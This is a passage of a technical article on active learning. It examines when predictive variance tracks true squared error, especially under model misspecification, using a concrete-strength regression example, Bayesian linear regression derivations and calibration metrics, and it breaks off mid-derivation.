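# Predictive variance and true error under model misspecification, and what this means for active learning

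## Predictive variance, squared error and choosing data by uncertainty

In active learning, an algorithm helps choose the data it learns from. Machine learning algorithms are usually given a full set of examples collected by a programmer, each an input paired with the correct output (its *label*). An active learning algorithm instead starts with a few labelled examples and repeatedly selects the next input for a person or an instrument to label. This suits problems where inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

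Many learning algorithms return a variance with each prediction, which estimates how far off the prediction may be. A popular rule for choosing data is to label the input with the largest variance. This works if the variance is large where the predictions are wrong. But the variance is usually calculated on the assumption that the learner can represent the true relation between inputs and outputs. When it cannot, the inputs with the largest variance may not be those with the largest error, and choosing inputs by variance can lead to worse predictions than choosing them at random.

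### A regression problem with costly labels

Suppose a laboratory wants to predict the compressive strength of concrete from the ratio of water to cement in the mix. To get one label, technicians have to cast a specimen, let it harden for four weeks and crush it. *Active Learning with Statistical Models* (Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan, 1996) notes that in industry a training point may take days to gather and cost thousands of dollars.

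*Regression* is predicting a number from an input, such as the strength of concrete from its water-cement ratio $x$. The *true function* $f(x)$ is the mean strength, in megapascals, of concrete with that ratio. Two specimens of the same recipe break at slightly different loads, so the measured strength of a specimen, its label, is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the *noise variance*.

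The *model class* is the set of functions the learner can represent. Suppose the laboratory fits straight lines. Strength drops steeply with the first additions of water and more gently after that, so $f$ is not a straight line and lies outside the model class. This is *misspecification*, which *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) defines as the case where no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true function. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) calls a true function *realizable* if it is inside the class and *non-realizable* if it is outside.

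The *test distribution* is the distribution of inputs on which the learner will be judged, here the mixes that customers will order. If $\hat y(x)$ is the learner's prediction, its squared error at one input is $(\hat y(x) - f(x))^2$, and its *test error* is the average of that quantity over the test distribution:

$$R(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{test}}\big[(\hat y(x) - f(x))^2\big].$$

We measure error against $f$ rather than fresh labels because no predictor can remove the noise. The *best-in-class function*, $\bar f$, is the member of the model class with the lowest test error. It depends on both the class and the test distribution. For example, if customers mostly order wet mixes, the best line fits the curve closely at high ratios and poorly at low ones.

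*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) quantifies misspecification as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the true distribution of labels and that of the best-fitting model. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, this equals the average squared difference between $f$ and $\bar f$, divided by $2\sigma^2$. The paper also restates the standard result that, when data are collected passively, the learner's predictions approach those of the best-fitting model as labels accumulate. With enough randomly chosen specimens, then, the laboratory ends up with the best straight line, and crushing more specimens does not remove that line's error.

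### Predictive variance and its two parts

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over its parameters (for a line, the intercept and the slope) and updates it with each label to obtain a posterior distribution. Every parameter value gives a prediction at $x$, so the posterior gives a spread of predictions. Rahmati, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Uncertainty-based Active Learning Under Model Mismatch*, write the *predictive variance* of such a learner, for polynomial models, as

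$$\sigma_p^2(x) = \sigma^2 + \phi(x)^\top \Sigma_p\, \phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the terms of the polynomial, $(1, x)$ for a line, and $\Sigma_p$ is the posterior covariance matrix of the parameters. The first part is the noise variance, which more data cannot reduce. The second part is the *model variance*, written $v(x)$ from here on. It comes from not knowing the parameters, it shrinks as labels come in, and many authors call it epistemic uncertainty.

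For a line with a very vague prior the model variance has a simple form. With $n$ labelled inputs whose mean is $\bar x$ and whose squared deviations from that mean add up to $S$,

$$v(x) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{S}\right).$$

Suppose the laboratory has crushed five specimens, at ratios 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the noise variance is 4. Then $\bar x = 0.5$ and $S = 0.025$. The model variance is 0.8 at the mean ratio and 7.2 at a ratio of 0.7, nine times as much. Statisticians call the bracket the *leverage* of the input $x$, because it also determines how strongly a label at $x$ would pull the fitted line.

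### Squared bias and model variance

The model variance is one of two components of the learner's expected squared error. Imagine that the laboratory could repeat its whole experiment many times, with the same five mixes but fresh specimens, and refit the line each time. Write $D$ for the data set, which changes with each repetition. Adding and subtracting the average prediction inside the square gives

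$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat y(x) - f(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_D[\hat y(x)] - f(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat y(x) - \mathbb{E}_D[\hat y(x)])^2\big].$$

The cross term is zero because deviations from an average have mean zero. The first term on the right is the *squared bias*, the squared gap between the average prediction and the truth, and the second is the variance of the prediction. Cohn and colleagues include a third term, the noise variance, because they measure error against a fresh label at $x$.

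The expectation $\mathbb{E}_D$ averages over the labels of the training set. In active learning the training inputs stay fixed, since the learner chose them. The noise term averages over fresh labels at the single input $x$, and the test error also averages over inputs from the test distribution.

Suppose the true strength at a ratio of 0.7 is 27 and the refitted lines predict 24 on average, so the squared bias is 9. The variance of the refitted prediction is 7.2. For a line with a vague prior, this equals the model variance the learner computes. The expected squared error is therefore 16.2, but the learner estimates it as 7.2.

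Rahmati and colleagues use the same equation but average over parameter values drawn from the posterior, given the one data set the laboratory has. The variance term is then the model variance by definition. Their "bias" term is the squared error of the posterior mean prediction based on that data set. It includes error caused by noise in the data, so with finite data it is usually above zero even when the model class contains $f$. Both versions use the same terms, so readers have to check which one a paper means.

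### Choosing which input to label

The commonest form of active learning is *pool-based*. The laboratory has a large list of mixes it could test, the pool, and proceeds in a loop:

1. Fit the model to the labelled examples collected so far.
2. Compute a *selection score* (many papers say *acquisition function*) for every input still in the pool.
3. Label the input with the highest score.
4. Move that input from the pool to the labelled set and return to step 1, until the predictions are good enough or the budget runs out.

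*Uncertainty sampling* uses the predictive variance as the score. If the noise variance is the same at every input, predictive variance and model variance rank the inputs in the same order. If some mixes are much noisier than others, the two rankings can differ, and predictive variance may favour inputs where a label gives little information. In the running example, with a pool of ratios from 0.3 to 0.8, the model variance is highest, at 15.2, for a ratio of 0.8. Testing one specimen at that ratio reduces it to about 3.2.

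The baseline for comparison is *random sampling*, which labels inputs drawn at random from the test distribution. It takes little computation, and it also gives the learner useful information. Freund, Seung and colleagues observed that random examples provide information about the distribution of future test inputs as well as about the mapping, and that a learner which constructs its own inputs lacks this information about the distribution. A pool drawn from the test distribution keeps the information available, but any selection rule that prefers some inputs still produces *covariate shift*, meaning that the labelled inputs are distributed differently from the test inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

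There is a second way to use variance, and it often gives different queries. Instead of labelling the most uncertain input, the learner can label the input that would most reduce the variance averaged over the test distribution. For a linear model, a label at a candidate input $\tilde x$ lowers the model variance at another input $x$ by

$$\frac{c(x,\tilde x)^2}{\sigma^2 + v(\tilde x)},$$

where $c(x,\tilde x)$ is the posterior covariance of the two predictions, a measure of how far they move together. The averaging rule scores a candidate by the mean of this quantity over test inputs.

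A small calculation with made-up numbers shows the difference. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and 100 mixes represent the test distribution. One exotic mix has model variance 4 and zero covariance with every other mix. Fifty ordinary mixes each have model variance 2 and covariance 1 with each of the other forty-nine. Uncertainty sampling picks the exotic mix. Its label lowers the variance at that mix by 3.2 and nowhere else, so the average variance falls by about 0.03. Labeling any ordinary mix lowers the average by about 0.18, more than five times as much.

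The same contrast appears with Gaussian processes, flexible models that assume nearby inputs have similar outputs. *Chapter 6 Model-based Design for GPs* compares designs that maximise the information gained with designs that minimise average predictive variance. The first kind place many points at the boundary of the input region. The second avoid the boundary because, in two dimensions, a point on an edge covers only half as much of the region as an interior point, and a point in a corner only a quarter.

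### The assumption behind variance-based selection

Cohn and colleagues built their method on the averaging rule. At each step, their program draws reference points from the input distribution and estimates how labeling each candidate would change the variance at those points, averaged over the labels the candidate might receive. It then queries the candidate that would leave the lowest average variance across the reference points. In their experiments, the program compared 64 random candidates using 64 reference points. On a simulated two-joint robot arm, a model with 60 Gaussians trained this way consistently had a third of the error it had under random sampling.

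The derivation explicitly assumes that the learner is approximately unbiased, meaning that its squared bias is negligible next to its mean squared error. Minimising variance minimises error only under this assumption. In their discussion, Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring bias can lead to significant errors when the bias is not small, and they name actively reducing it as the most important next step. Cohn's follow-up, *Minimizing Statistical Bias with Queries*, addresses this problem and describes truly unbiased learners as rare. Misspecification is only one source of bias. Even when the model class contains the true function, the learning algorithm and its settings generally introduce some bias, and a Bayesian learner is unbiased only if its prior is exactly right.

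MacKay had already raised this concern in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992), which derives three criteria for selecting data, each for a different thing a learner might want information about. All three assume that the hypothesis space is correct, and MacKay warned in the abstract that this "may prove to be their main weakness". Tang and colleagues explain that the assumption matters more in active learning than in ordinary fitting because an active learner relies on its model both to choose the data and to draw conclusions from them.

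*Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design* treated a network's output variance as an estimate of its own mean squared error and tested whether reducing one reduced the other. For a network trained on 50 examples from a robot-arm task, some queries greatly reduced the variance but barely changed the error, although variance-guided exploration still beat random exploration on the task. Cohn's explanation was that training can settle on a poor solution in which the network makes wrong predictions with low variance, so the learner skips useful queries and explores where its predictions are already right. This is a failure of optimisation rather than of the model class, but misspecification can be expected to produce the same mismatch between variance and error.

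### The argument in four premises

The general claim about when uncertainty sampling works turns on *tracking*, meaning agreement between model variance and squared error across inputs. The agreement can be in value, in proportion or only in rank order. Rank order is enough for choosing a query, as Rahmati and colleagues note, since a selection score only has to put the candidates in the right sequence. Their analysis supplies the main steps of an argument that runs as follows:

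1. If the model class contains $f$, the predictive variance ranks inputs by their expected squared error.
2. If the class does not contain $f$, part of the error is invisible to the variance.
3. Querying by variance then puts labels where they fail to lower the test error.
4. So uncertainty sampling helps exactly when the variance tracks the error.

Premise 1 can be proved, but the proof needs conditions on the prior and the noise as well as on the model class. The missing 9 in the concrete example illustrates Premise 2. Premise 3 concerns what happens over many rounds of labelling, and it could fail because a point chosen for a bad reason may still improve the fit once it is labelled.

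Premise 4 goes further than the other three, because "exactly when" means that variance tracking error is both sufficient and necessary for uncertainty sampling to beat random sampling. The exotic mix already casts doubt on sufficiency. Nothing in that calculation made the variance wrong, yet labeling the most uncertain mix would lower the average variance by only 0.03, while labeling a random mix would lower it by at least 0.09 in expectation, because half of the mixes are ordinary. But that is only the first label, and uncertainty sampling moves on to other mixes once the exotic one is labeled, so the example doesn't show which method is ahead after twenty labels.

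## When predictive variance equals expected squared error

The first premise, that variance ranks inputs by their expected squared error when the model class contains $f$, rests on a short proof for Bayesian linear regression. The proof shows that the model variance equals the expected squared error under certain conditions, and which conditions the equality needs.

### The posterior and the proof

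A model is linear in this sense if its prediction is a weighted sum of fixed terms, $\phi(x)^\top\theta$, so polynomials count as well as straight lines. The learner starts with a Gaussian prior on the weights, $\theta \sim N(\mu_0, \Sigma_0)$, and assumes that labels have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one row $\phi(x_i)^\top$ for each labelled input, and let $\mathbf y$ be the list of labels. The posterior is also Gaussian, with covariance and mean

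$$\Sigma_p = \Big(\Sigma_0^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_p = \Sigma_p\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0 + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top \mathbf y\Big).$$

*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) gives these formulas for the case where $\Sigma_0$ is the identity matrix. The learner predicts $\phi(x)^\top\mu_p$, and its model variance is $v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\Sigma_p\,\phi(x)$. The labels $\mathbf y$ appear in the mean $\mu_p$ but not in the covariance $\Sigma_p$, so the model variance depends on which mixes the laboratory tested and not on the strengths it measured.

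Now suppose that the true weights really come from the prior and that the noise really is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' theorem, the true weights then follow the posterior distribution once the data $D$ are known. The true value $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top\theta$ has mean $\phi(x)^\top\mu_p$ and variance $v(x)$ given $D$. Since the learner's prediction is that mean,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(x)^\top\mu_p - f(x))^2 \,\big|\, D\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\,\big|\,D\big) = v(x).$$

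The right-hand side does not contain the labels, so averaging over all the labels the laboratory might have obtained leaves it unchanged. Sollich makes the same argument for Gaussian processes in *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*. A "student" model learns from data that a "teacher" model generates, and the student's estimate of its own error is correct if the two models are identical. *Random walk kernels and learning curves for Gaussian process regression* (2012) calls this the matched case.

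### A one-parameter example

The model $y = \theta x + \text{noise}$ has prior $\theta \sim N(0,1)$ and noise variance 1. After a single label $y$ at $x = 1$, the posterior of $\theta$ has mean $y/2$ and variance $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, so the model variance at $x = 1$ is also 0.5.

For a fixed $\theta$, the prediction $y/2$ averages $\theta/2$, so its squared bias is $\theta^2/4$. Its variance over repeated labels is $1/4$. The expected squared error is

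$$\frac{1+\theta^2}{4},$$

which is 0.25 if $\theta = 0$ and 1.25 if $\theta = 2$. Under the prior, $\theta^2$ averages 1, so the error averages 0.5, the same as the model variance. The equality holds on average over the prior and not for each truth. The learner overestimates its error whenever $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which happens in about 68% of draws, and underestimates it in the rest.

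Half of the model variance of 0.5 is squared bias, because the prior pulls the estimate toward zero, and the other half is variance from noisy labels. With the very vague prior of the concrete example, there is no pull and no bias inside the model class, so the equality holds for every straight line separately.

In the one-parameter model, the error for a given $\theta$ is the same multiple of the model variance at every input, so ranking inputs by variance always ranks them correctly by error. With more parameters, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the laboratory sells two unrelated products, A and B. Each has its own parameter, the departure of its strength from a handbook value, with prior $N(0,1)$ and noise variance 1. The laboratory has tested A once and has never tested B. The model variance is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so uncertainty sampling tests B. If the true departures are 2 for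 A and 0.5 for B, the expected squared errors are 1.25 and 0.25, so the ranking is reversed even though every assumption is correct. Premise 1 is true only if "expected" includes an average over the prior.

### Why Rahmati and colleagues find twice the variance

Rahmati and colleagues analyse the matched case for polynomials and obtain a mean squared error of $2\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma_p\,\phi(x)$, twice the model variance. The factor of two arises because they average the error over posterior draws, which gives the expected error of a learner that predicts with one curve drawn at random from the posterior instead of the posterior mean.

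Given the data, the true value $f(x)$ and the value of the random curve at $x$ are independent draws from the same distribution, which has variance $v(x)$. Their difference has mean zero and variance $2v(x)$, because the variances of independent draws add. *Extending Model-x Framework to Missing Data* (2022) proves this in three lines without a Gaussian assumption. The same factor of two appears in image restoration, where *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) compares a random plausible image with the average of all plausible images.

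A learner can reduce the extra error of a single posterior draw by averaging several draws. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) proves that the mean of $P$ posterior draws has $(P+1)/P$ times the minimum expected squared error. This factor is 2 for one draw and 1.1 for ten. In the one-parameter example, a single draw has an expected squared error of 1, compared with 0.5 for the posterior mean.

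The factor of two does not affect which queries are chosen in the matched case, because doubling every value preserves their order. Outside the matched case, the choice of error measure matters. Rahmati and colleagues use a measure that adds the model variance to the squared error of the posterior mean, so part of its agreement with the variance is built in. Suppose the posterior mean has squared error 4 at one input, where the model variance is 1, and squared error 1 at another, where the model variance is 5. Their measure gives 5 and 6, so it ranks the second input as worse, as the variance does. But a learner that predicts with the posterior mean has four times as much squared error at the first input.

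### Which failures more labels repair

The proof used three conditions: the model class contains $f$, the assumed noise variance is right, and the prior is the distribution from which the truth comes. Suppose that the class is right but the true prior covariance is $\Sigma_*$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma_*^2$. Subtracting the true weights from the posterior mean gives

$$\mu_p - \theta = \Sigma_p\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}(\mu_0 - \theta) + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\varepsilon\Big),$$

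where $\varepsilon$ is the list of noise values. The first term comes from the prior and the second from the noise. Squaring and averaging gives the expected squared error

$$\phi(x)^\top\,\Sigma_p\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\Sigma_*\Sigma_0^{-1} + \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi\Big)\Sigma_p\,\phi(x).$$

If both assumptions are right, the bracket equals $\Sigma_p^{-1}$ and the whole expression reduces to $v(x)$. Sollich derives the corresponding formula for Gaussian processes.

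The table applies this to the one-parameter model, with a learner that assumes prior and noise variances of 1. It shows the expected squared error divided by the model variance after $n$ labels at $x = 1$. In the last row, the true function equals 1 at $x = 1$ and 3 at $x = 2$, which no line through the origin can match. The ratio in that row is for $x = 2$.

| What is wrong | 1 label | 9 labels | 99 labels | As $n$ grows |
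|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True prior variance is 9 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.08 | tends to 1 |
| True noise variance is 4 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.97 | tends to 4 |
| Model class | 2.5 | 4.5 | 27 | grows without limit |

The effect of a wrong prior shrinks as labels accumulate. The ratio in that row is $(9+n)/(n+1)$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows because each label adds information while the prior's contribution stays fixed. However, the labels must bear on the parameter whose prior is wrong. If the prior for product B is wrong, testing product A a hundred times does not correct it.

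More labels do not correct a wrong noise variance unless the learner estimates it from the data. If the mistake is the same at every input, the ratio of expected squared error to model variance approaches the same constant everywhere as labels accumulate on all the parameters, so the ranking ends up approximately right. With few labels, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the true noise variance is 4 for both products, the learner assumes 1, and the laboratory has again tested A once and B never. The model variance is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, but the expected squared errors, averaged over the prior, are 1.25 and 1. The ranking can also be wrong with many labels if the noise variance differs between inputs and the learner assumes that it does not. Suppose the noise variance is 1 for A and 9 for B, and the laboratory has tested A five times and B ten times. A learner that assumes 1 for both computes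 model variances of 0.17 and 0.09, but the expected squared errors are 0.17 and 0.75.

With a wrong model class, the model variance at $x=2$ falls toward zero as labels accumulate at $x=1$, but the error at $x=2$ settles near 1. Rahmati and colleagues derive the general expression for the error of polynomials whose order is too low, and it includes terms that the variance lacks.

### What the Bernstein–von Mises theorem adds

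The proof of equality averages over true parameters drawn from the prior, but a laboratory works with a single true parameter. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers this case for large samples, and *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) gives the standard version. With many independent observations and a correct model, the posterior is approximately normal, and its centre is the true parameter plus a random shift, which is the error of the estimate. The posterior and the shift have the same covariance, the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameter. The posterior's spread therefore approaches the expected error for each true parameter, and the prior's influence disappears. In the one-parameter model with $\theta = 2$, the ratio of expected squared error to variance is $(4+n)/(n+1)$, which is 2.5 after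 one label and 1.03 after 99.

Rahmati and colleagues cite the theorem to justify variance as a selection score and to argue that their bias term vanishes as labels accumulate. The bias does vanish in absolute terms, but the model variance vanishes at the same rate. In their matched result, the two terms are equal at every sample size, on average over the prior, which is why the total is $2v(x)$. A vanishing bias therefore does not by itself show that variance tracks error. The useful part of the theorem is that the two covariances match.

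The theorem has several conditions:

- The model class contains the true distribution of labels.
- The model is regular: a single parameter value fits best, and the Fisher information is finite and positive definite around it.
- The prior density is continuous near the true parameter and positive there.
- The observations are independent draws from one distribution, and their number is large compared with the number of parameters.

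Active learning violates the last condition, since the learner chooses each input based on earlier data. Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, proved the first Bernstein-von Mises theorem for such data. It covers linear models with Gaussian noise and allows any rule for choosing the next input. The theorem requires the information in the least-explored direction to grow without limit, and faster than the logarithm of the information in the best-explored one. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the least-squares estimate, and the influence of the prior disappears. This convergence can be logarithmically slow for rules that rarely sample some options.

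Du and colleagues also found that the posterior can converge to the usual large-sample normal approximation even when the estimate does not have that distribution, so credible intervals miss the truth more often than they should. This happens when the choice of inputs depends on earlier labels in an unstable way. For example, it happens when Thompson sampling, which samples options in proportion to their probability of being best, runs in batches and two options are equally good.

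Uncertainty sampling with a linear model avoids this particular problem if the noise variance is fixed in advance. Because $\Sigma_p$ does not depend on the labels, the laboratory could write down the whole sequence of mixes before crushing the first specimen. The choice of inputs is then exactly independent of the noise values. Re-estimating the noise variance, or any other setting of the model, from the labels breaks this independence.

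If the model class is wrong, the posterior covariance no longer matches how the estimate actually varies around the best-fitting parameter. A different matrix, the sandwich covariance, describes that variation. *Variational bagging* (2025) concludes that credible sets then generally lose their stated coverage, even for the best-fitting parameter. Under misspecification, the predictive variance therefore omits the error of the best function in the class and can also misstate the learner's uncertainty about which function that is.

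### Three senses of tracking and how to measure them

Predictive variance can match expected squared error in value, in proportion, or in rank order. They match in value if they are equal at every input. They match in proportion if the expected squared error is the same multiple of the variance at every input, as when the model assumes a quarter of the true noise variance and there are many labels. They match in rank order if inputs with larger variance only have to have larger expected squared error. Each kind of match implies the next.

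Uncertainty sampling uses only the top of the variance ranking in each round. A rule that minimizes the average variance over the test distribution needs more than the ranking, because it adds up variances from different inputs, and distorting them unevenly can change which candidate gives the smallest total. Deciding when the predictions are good enough to stop requires the variance to equal the expected squared error.

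To check any of these, the laboratory needs labelled examples from the test distribution that it did not use for fitting. A held-out label includes noise, so it is natural to compare the squared error against the label with the predictive variance that includes noise variance.

Coverage is a common check of whether predictive variance equals expected squared error in value. It is the share of held-out labels that fall within one, two and three predictive standard deviations of the prediction. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) lists the targets for Gaussian errors as 0.68, 0.95 and 0.997. Coverage is an average over all inputs, so opposite mistakes can cancel. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (2023), Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues made the errors 25% too large where the stated uncertainty was low and 20% too small where it was high, and the overall distribution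 of errors still looked almost perfectly calibrated.

A recommended check is to sort the held-out examples into bins by stated variance and plot the root mean squared error in each bin against the root of the mean variance. If the values agree, the points lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0. If they are only proportional, the line passes through the origin with a different slope. For a random forest trained on 1,000 molecules to predict a chemical property, the overall miscalibration rounded to 0.00, but the binned line had slope 0.55 and intercept 0.45, so the stated uncertainties were neither equal nor proportional to the errors.

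The usual statistic for rank order is Spearman's rank correlation between the stated uncertainties and the absolute errors. Even a learner with correct uncertainties does not reach 1, since an input with a large variance can have a small error by luck. Rasmussen and colleagues drew errors from the stated distributions and got a correlation of about 0.55. When the largest standard deviation was only three times the smallest, the correlation was 0.31. They therefore suggest simulating errors from the learner's uncertainties to find the value to expect if those uncertainties were correct. For their random forests, the simulated value was between 0.18 and 0.21 and the observed value was between 0.10 and 0.14, so the uncertainties ranked the errors better than chance but less well than correct uncertainties would have.

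Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, advise against Spearman's correlation and prefer the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). To compute it, one removes held-out examples in order of decreasing uncertainty and records the mean absolute error of those that remain, then repeats this in order of decreasing true error. The AUSE is the area between the two resulting curves after dividing both by the initial error. Zero is the best score, but the true distribution itself scored 0.23 on their synthetic data with varying noise, so an AUSE needs a reference value for comparison.

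When labels are expensive, there may be too few held-out labels to estimate any of these measures precisely. With 20 held-out specimens, the standard error is about 0.10 for coverage at one standard deviation and about 0.23 for a rank correlation. The laboratory therefore could not reliably distinguish a correct learner with an expected correlation of 0.31 from one whose variance is unrelated to its error.

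Where data are plentiful, measures of error ranking and calibration can disagree. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained groups of ten neural networks to predict the energies of molecules. Some groups trained only on scarce, accurate labels, and others trained first on plentiful, approximate ones. Both ranked their errors better on molecular configurations with higher energies than those in training than on configurations like those in training. However, calibration error on the higher-energy configurations was about four times as large for the groups trained only on accurate labels, and about seven times as large for those trained first on approximate labels.

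The pretrained networks had better ranking but worse calibration on these configurations. Tolloso and colleagues then selected 500 new examples for each group of networks from a pool of 2,500 of these configurations. The pretrained networks gained more from selection by uncertainty instead of at random. This fits the claim that selection needs only the ranking, but the two groups also differed in accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking.

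## What predictive variance leaves out when the true function is outside the model class

The checks in the previous section all need held-out labels, because a learner cannot detect a wrong model class from its model variance alone. With a fixed prior and noise variance, the model variance does not depend on the labels, so it stays the same however poorly the model fits them.

If the five concrete specimens had broken at 10, 90, 10, 90 and 10 megapascals, no straight line would come close to all five values. A learner that assumes a noise variance of 4 would still compute a model variance of 7.2 at a ratio of 0.7, the same as if the five strengths lay exactly on a line.

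*Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) extends this point to Gaussian processes and to every selection score built only from posterior variances and covariances, including the rule that minimises average variance. With fixed settings, no such score can identify by itself where the function varies most. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund were able to map where three of these scores place the next query, over 10,000 random sets of labelled inputs, without specifying any function to learn.

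More labels increase the ratio of expected squared error to model variance, as they did in the one-parameter model. If the laboratory crushes 20 specimens at each of the five ratios instead of one, the model variance at 0.7 falls from 7.2 to 0.36, in proportion to $1/n$, while the squared bias stays at 9. The expected squared error is then 26 times the model variance.

Low noise has a similar effect because the model variance is proportional to the noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.04, even the original five specimens would give a model variance of only 0.072 at 0.7. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024) studies this situation in atomistic simulation, where researchers fit fast models to the output of nearly deterministic calculations. Misspecification is the main source of uncertainty there, and standard Bayesian regression systematically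 understates it. The paper derives an alternative posterior over the parameters whose spread does not shrink to zero as the number of data points per parameter grows without limit.

### Polynomials of too low an order

Rahmati and colleagues work out what the variance omits when a learner fits a polynomial of order $p$ and the truth is a polynomial of higher order $l$. They average over true coefficients drawn from a known distribution, and assume that the learner's prior is right for the coefficients it does have. Their result is

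$$\text{MSE}(x) = P(x) + 2\,\text{Var}(x),$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ is the model variance. For a learner that predicts with the posterior mean instead of a random posterior draw, the expected squared error is $P(x) + \text{Var}(x)$.

Their $P(x)$ is a sum of five matrix terms, but it simplifies if the missing coefficients are independent of the others. Write $w_c$ for the missing coefficients, $\phi_c(x) = (x^{p+1},\dots,x^l)$ for the missing powers, and $\Phi_c$ for the matrix of those powers at the labelled inputs. Then

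$$P(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi_c(x)^\top w_c - \phi(x)^\top A\, w_c\big)^2\Big], \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Sigma_p\Phi^\top\Phi_c.$$

The first term in the bracket is the part of the true function that the learner has no terms for. The second is how far that missing part shifts the fitted polynomial at $x$ through its effect on the labels. So $P(x)$ is the average square of what remains after the fit has accounted for as much of the missing part as it can.

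The variance is a polynomial of degree $2p$ in $x$, and $P(x)$ has degree $2l$. For any constant $c$, the difference $\text{MSE}(x) - c\,\text{Var}(x)$ is a polynomial of degree $2l$. Its leading coefficient is the average square of the highest missing coefficient, which is positive, so the difference is zero at no more than $2l$ inputs. For a straight line fitted to a parabola, that means at most four, whichever inputs the learner has labelled. The error is therefore neither equal nor proportional to the variance across all inputs.

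A difference in polynomial degree does not rule out predictive variance and true error ranking inputs in the same order, which is what uncertainty sampling needs. For example, $x^2$ and $x^4$ rank all inputs between $-1$ and 1 identically. The degree also does not measure how much the mismatch matters. A parabola with a coefficient of 0.01 has the same degree as one with a coefficient of 10, but with ordinary noise, a learner would need a great many labels before the missing curvature of the first had any visible effect.

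Rahmati and colleagues also measured the gap between the error and twice the variance, using polynomials of order one to five on data from random cubic functions. The gap was large for orders one and two. It also appeared for orders four and five, although those classes contain every cubic, because under the prior the fourth- and fifth-order coefficients are non-zero, while in the true functions they are zero. More labels gradually correct that mismatch, but they cannot add the terms that the order-one and order-two models lack.

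### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Whether predictive variance ranks inputs in the same order as true error depends on which inputs the learner has already labelled. Suppose the true function is $f(x) = \beta x^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, and the learner fits a straight line with a very vague prior.

First suppose that the $n$ labels are split equally between the two ends. The true value is $\beta$ at both, so the average fitted line is flat at height $\beta$. The squared bias and the model variance are

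$$\beta^2(1-x^2)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2(1+x^2)}{n}.$$

Ranking the inputs by variance gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by squared bias, which is zero at the ends and largest in the middle.

Now suppose that the labels are spread evenly over the interval. The average line is flat at height $\beta/3$, and the two quantities become

$$\beta^2\big(x^2-\tfrac13\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2(1+3x^2)}{n}.$$

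The table gives values for $\beta = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 100 labels.

| Input $x$ | Squared bias, labels at the ends | Model variance, labels at the ends | Squared bias, labels spread evenly | Model variance, labels spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.130 | 0.016 | 0.094 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.444 | 0.040 |

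With labels at the ends, the expected squared error (squared bias plus variance) is 1.01 at $x=0$ and 0.02 at $x=1$. The learner's predictive variance is lower at $x=0$ than anywhere else on the interval, but the expected squared error there is about 50 times that at $x=1$.

With evenly spread labels, ranking inputs by variance partly matches ranking them by squared bias. Variance and squared bias are both largest at the ends of the interval, and both increase with distance from the centre once $|x|$ passes 0.58. Closer to the centre, squared bias falls with distance while variance rises. For two inputs drawn at random from the interval, the two rankings agree only 48% of the time, about the same as chance. But uncertainty sampling uses only the top of the variance ranking, which is correct here.

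Both cases follow from one formula for symmetric sets of labelled inputs. Let $m$ be the average of the squared inputs. The average line is flat at height $\beta m$, the squared bias is $\beta^2(x^2-m)^2$, and the variance is $\sigma^2(1+x^2/m)/n$. Ranking inputs by variance gives the same order as ranking them by squared bias where $|x|$ is above $\sqrt m$, and the reverse order where it is below. With labelled inputs at $\pm 0.1$, the ranking is right almost everywhere, yet the line fits badly, with a squared bias of $0.98\beta^2$ at the ends.

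The reversal also needs enough labels for the bias to outweigh the variance. With labels at the ends, the expected squared error is

$$\beta^2(1-x^2)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2(1+x^2)}{n},$$

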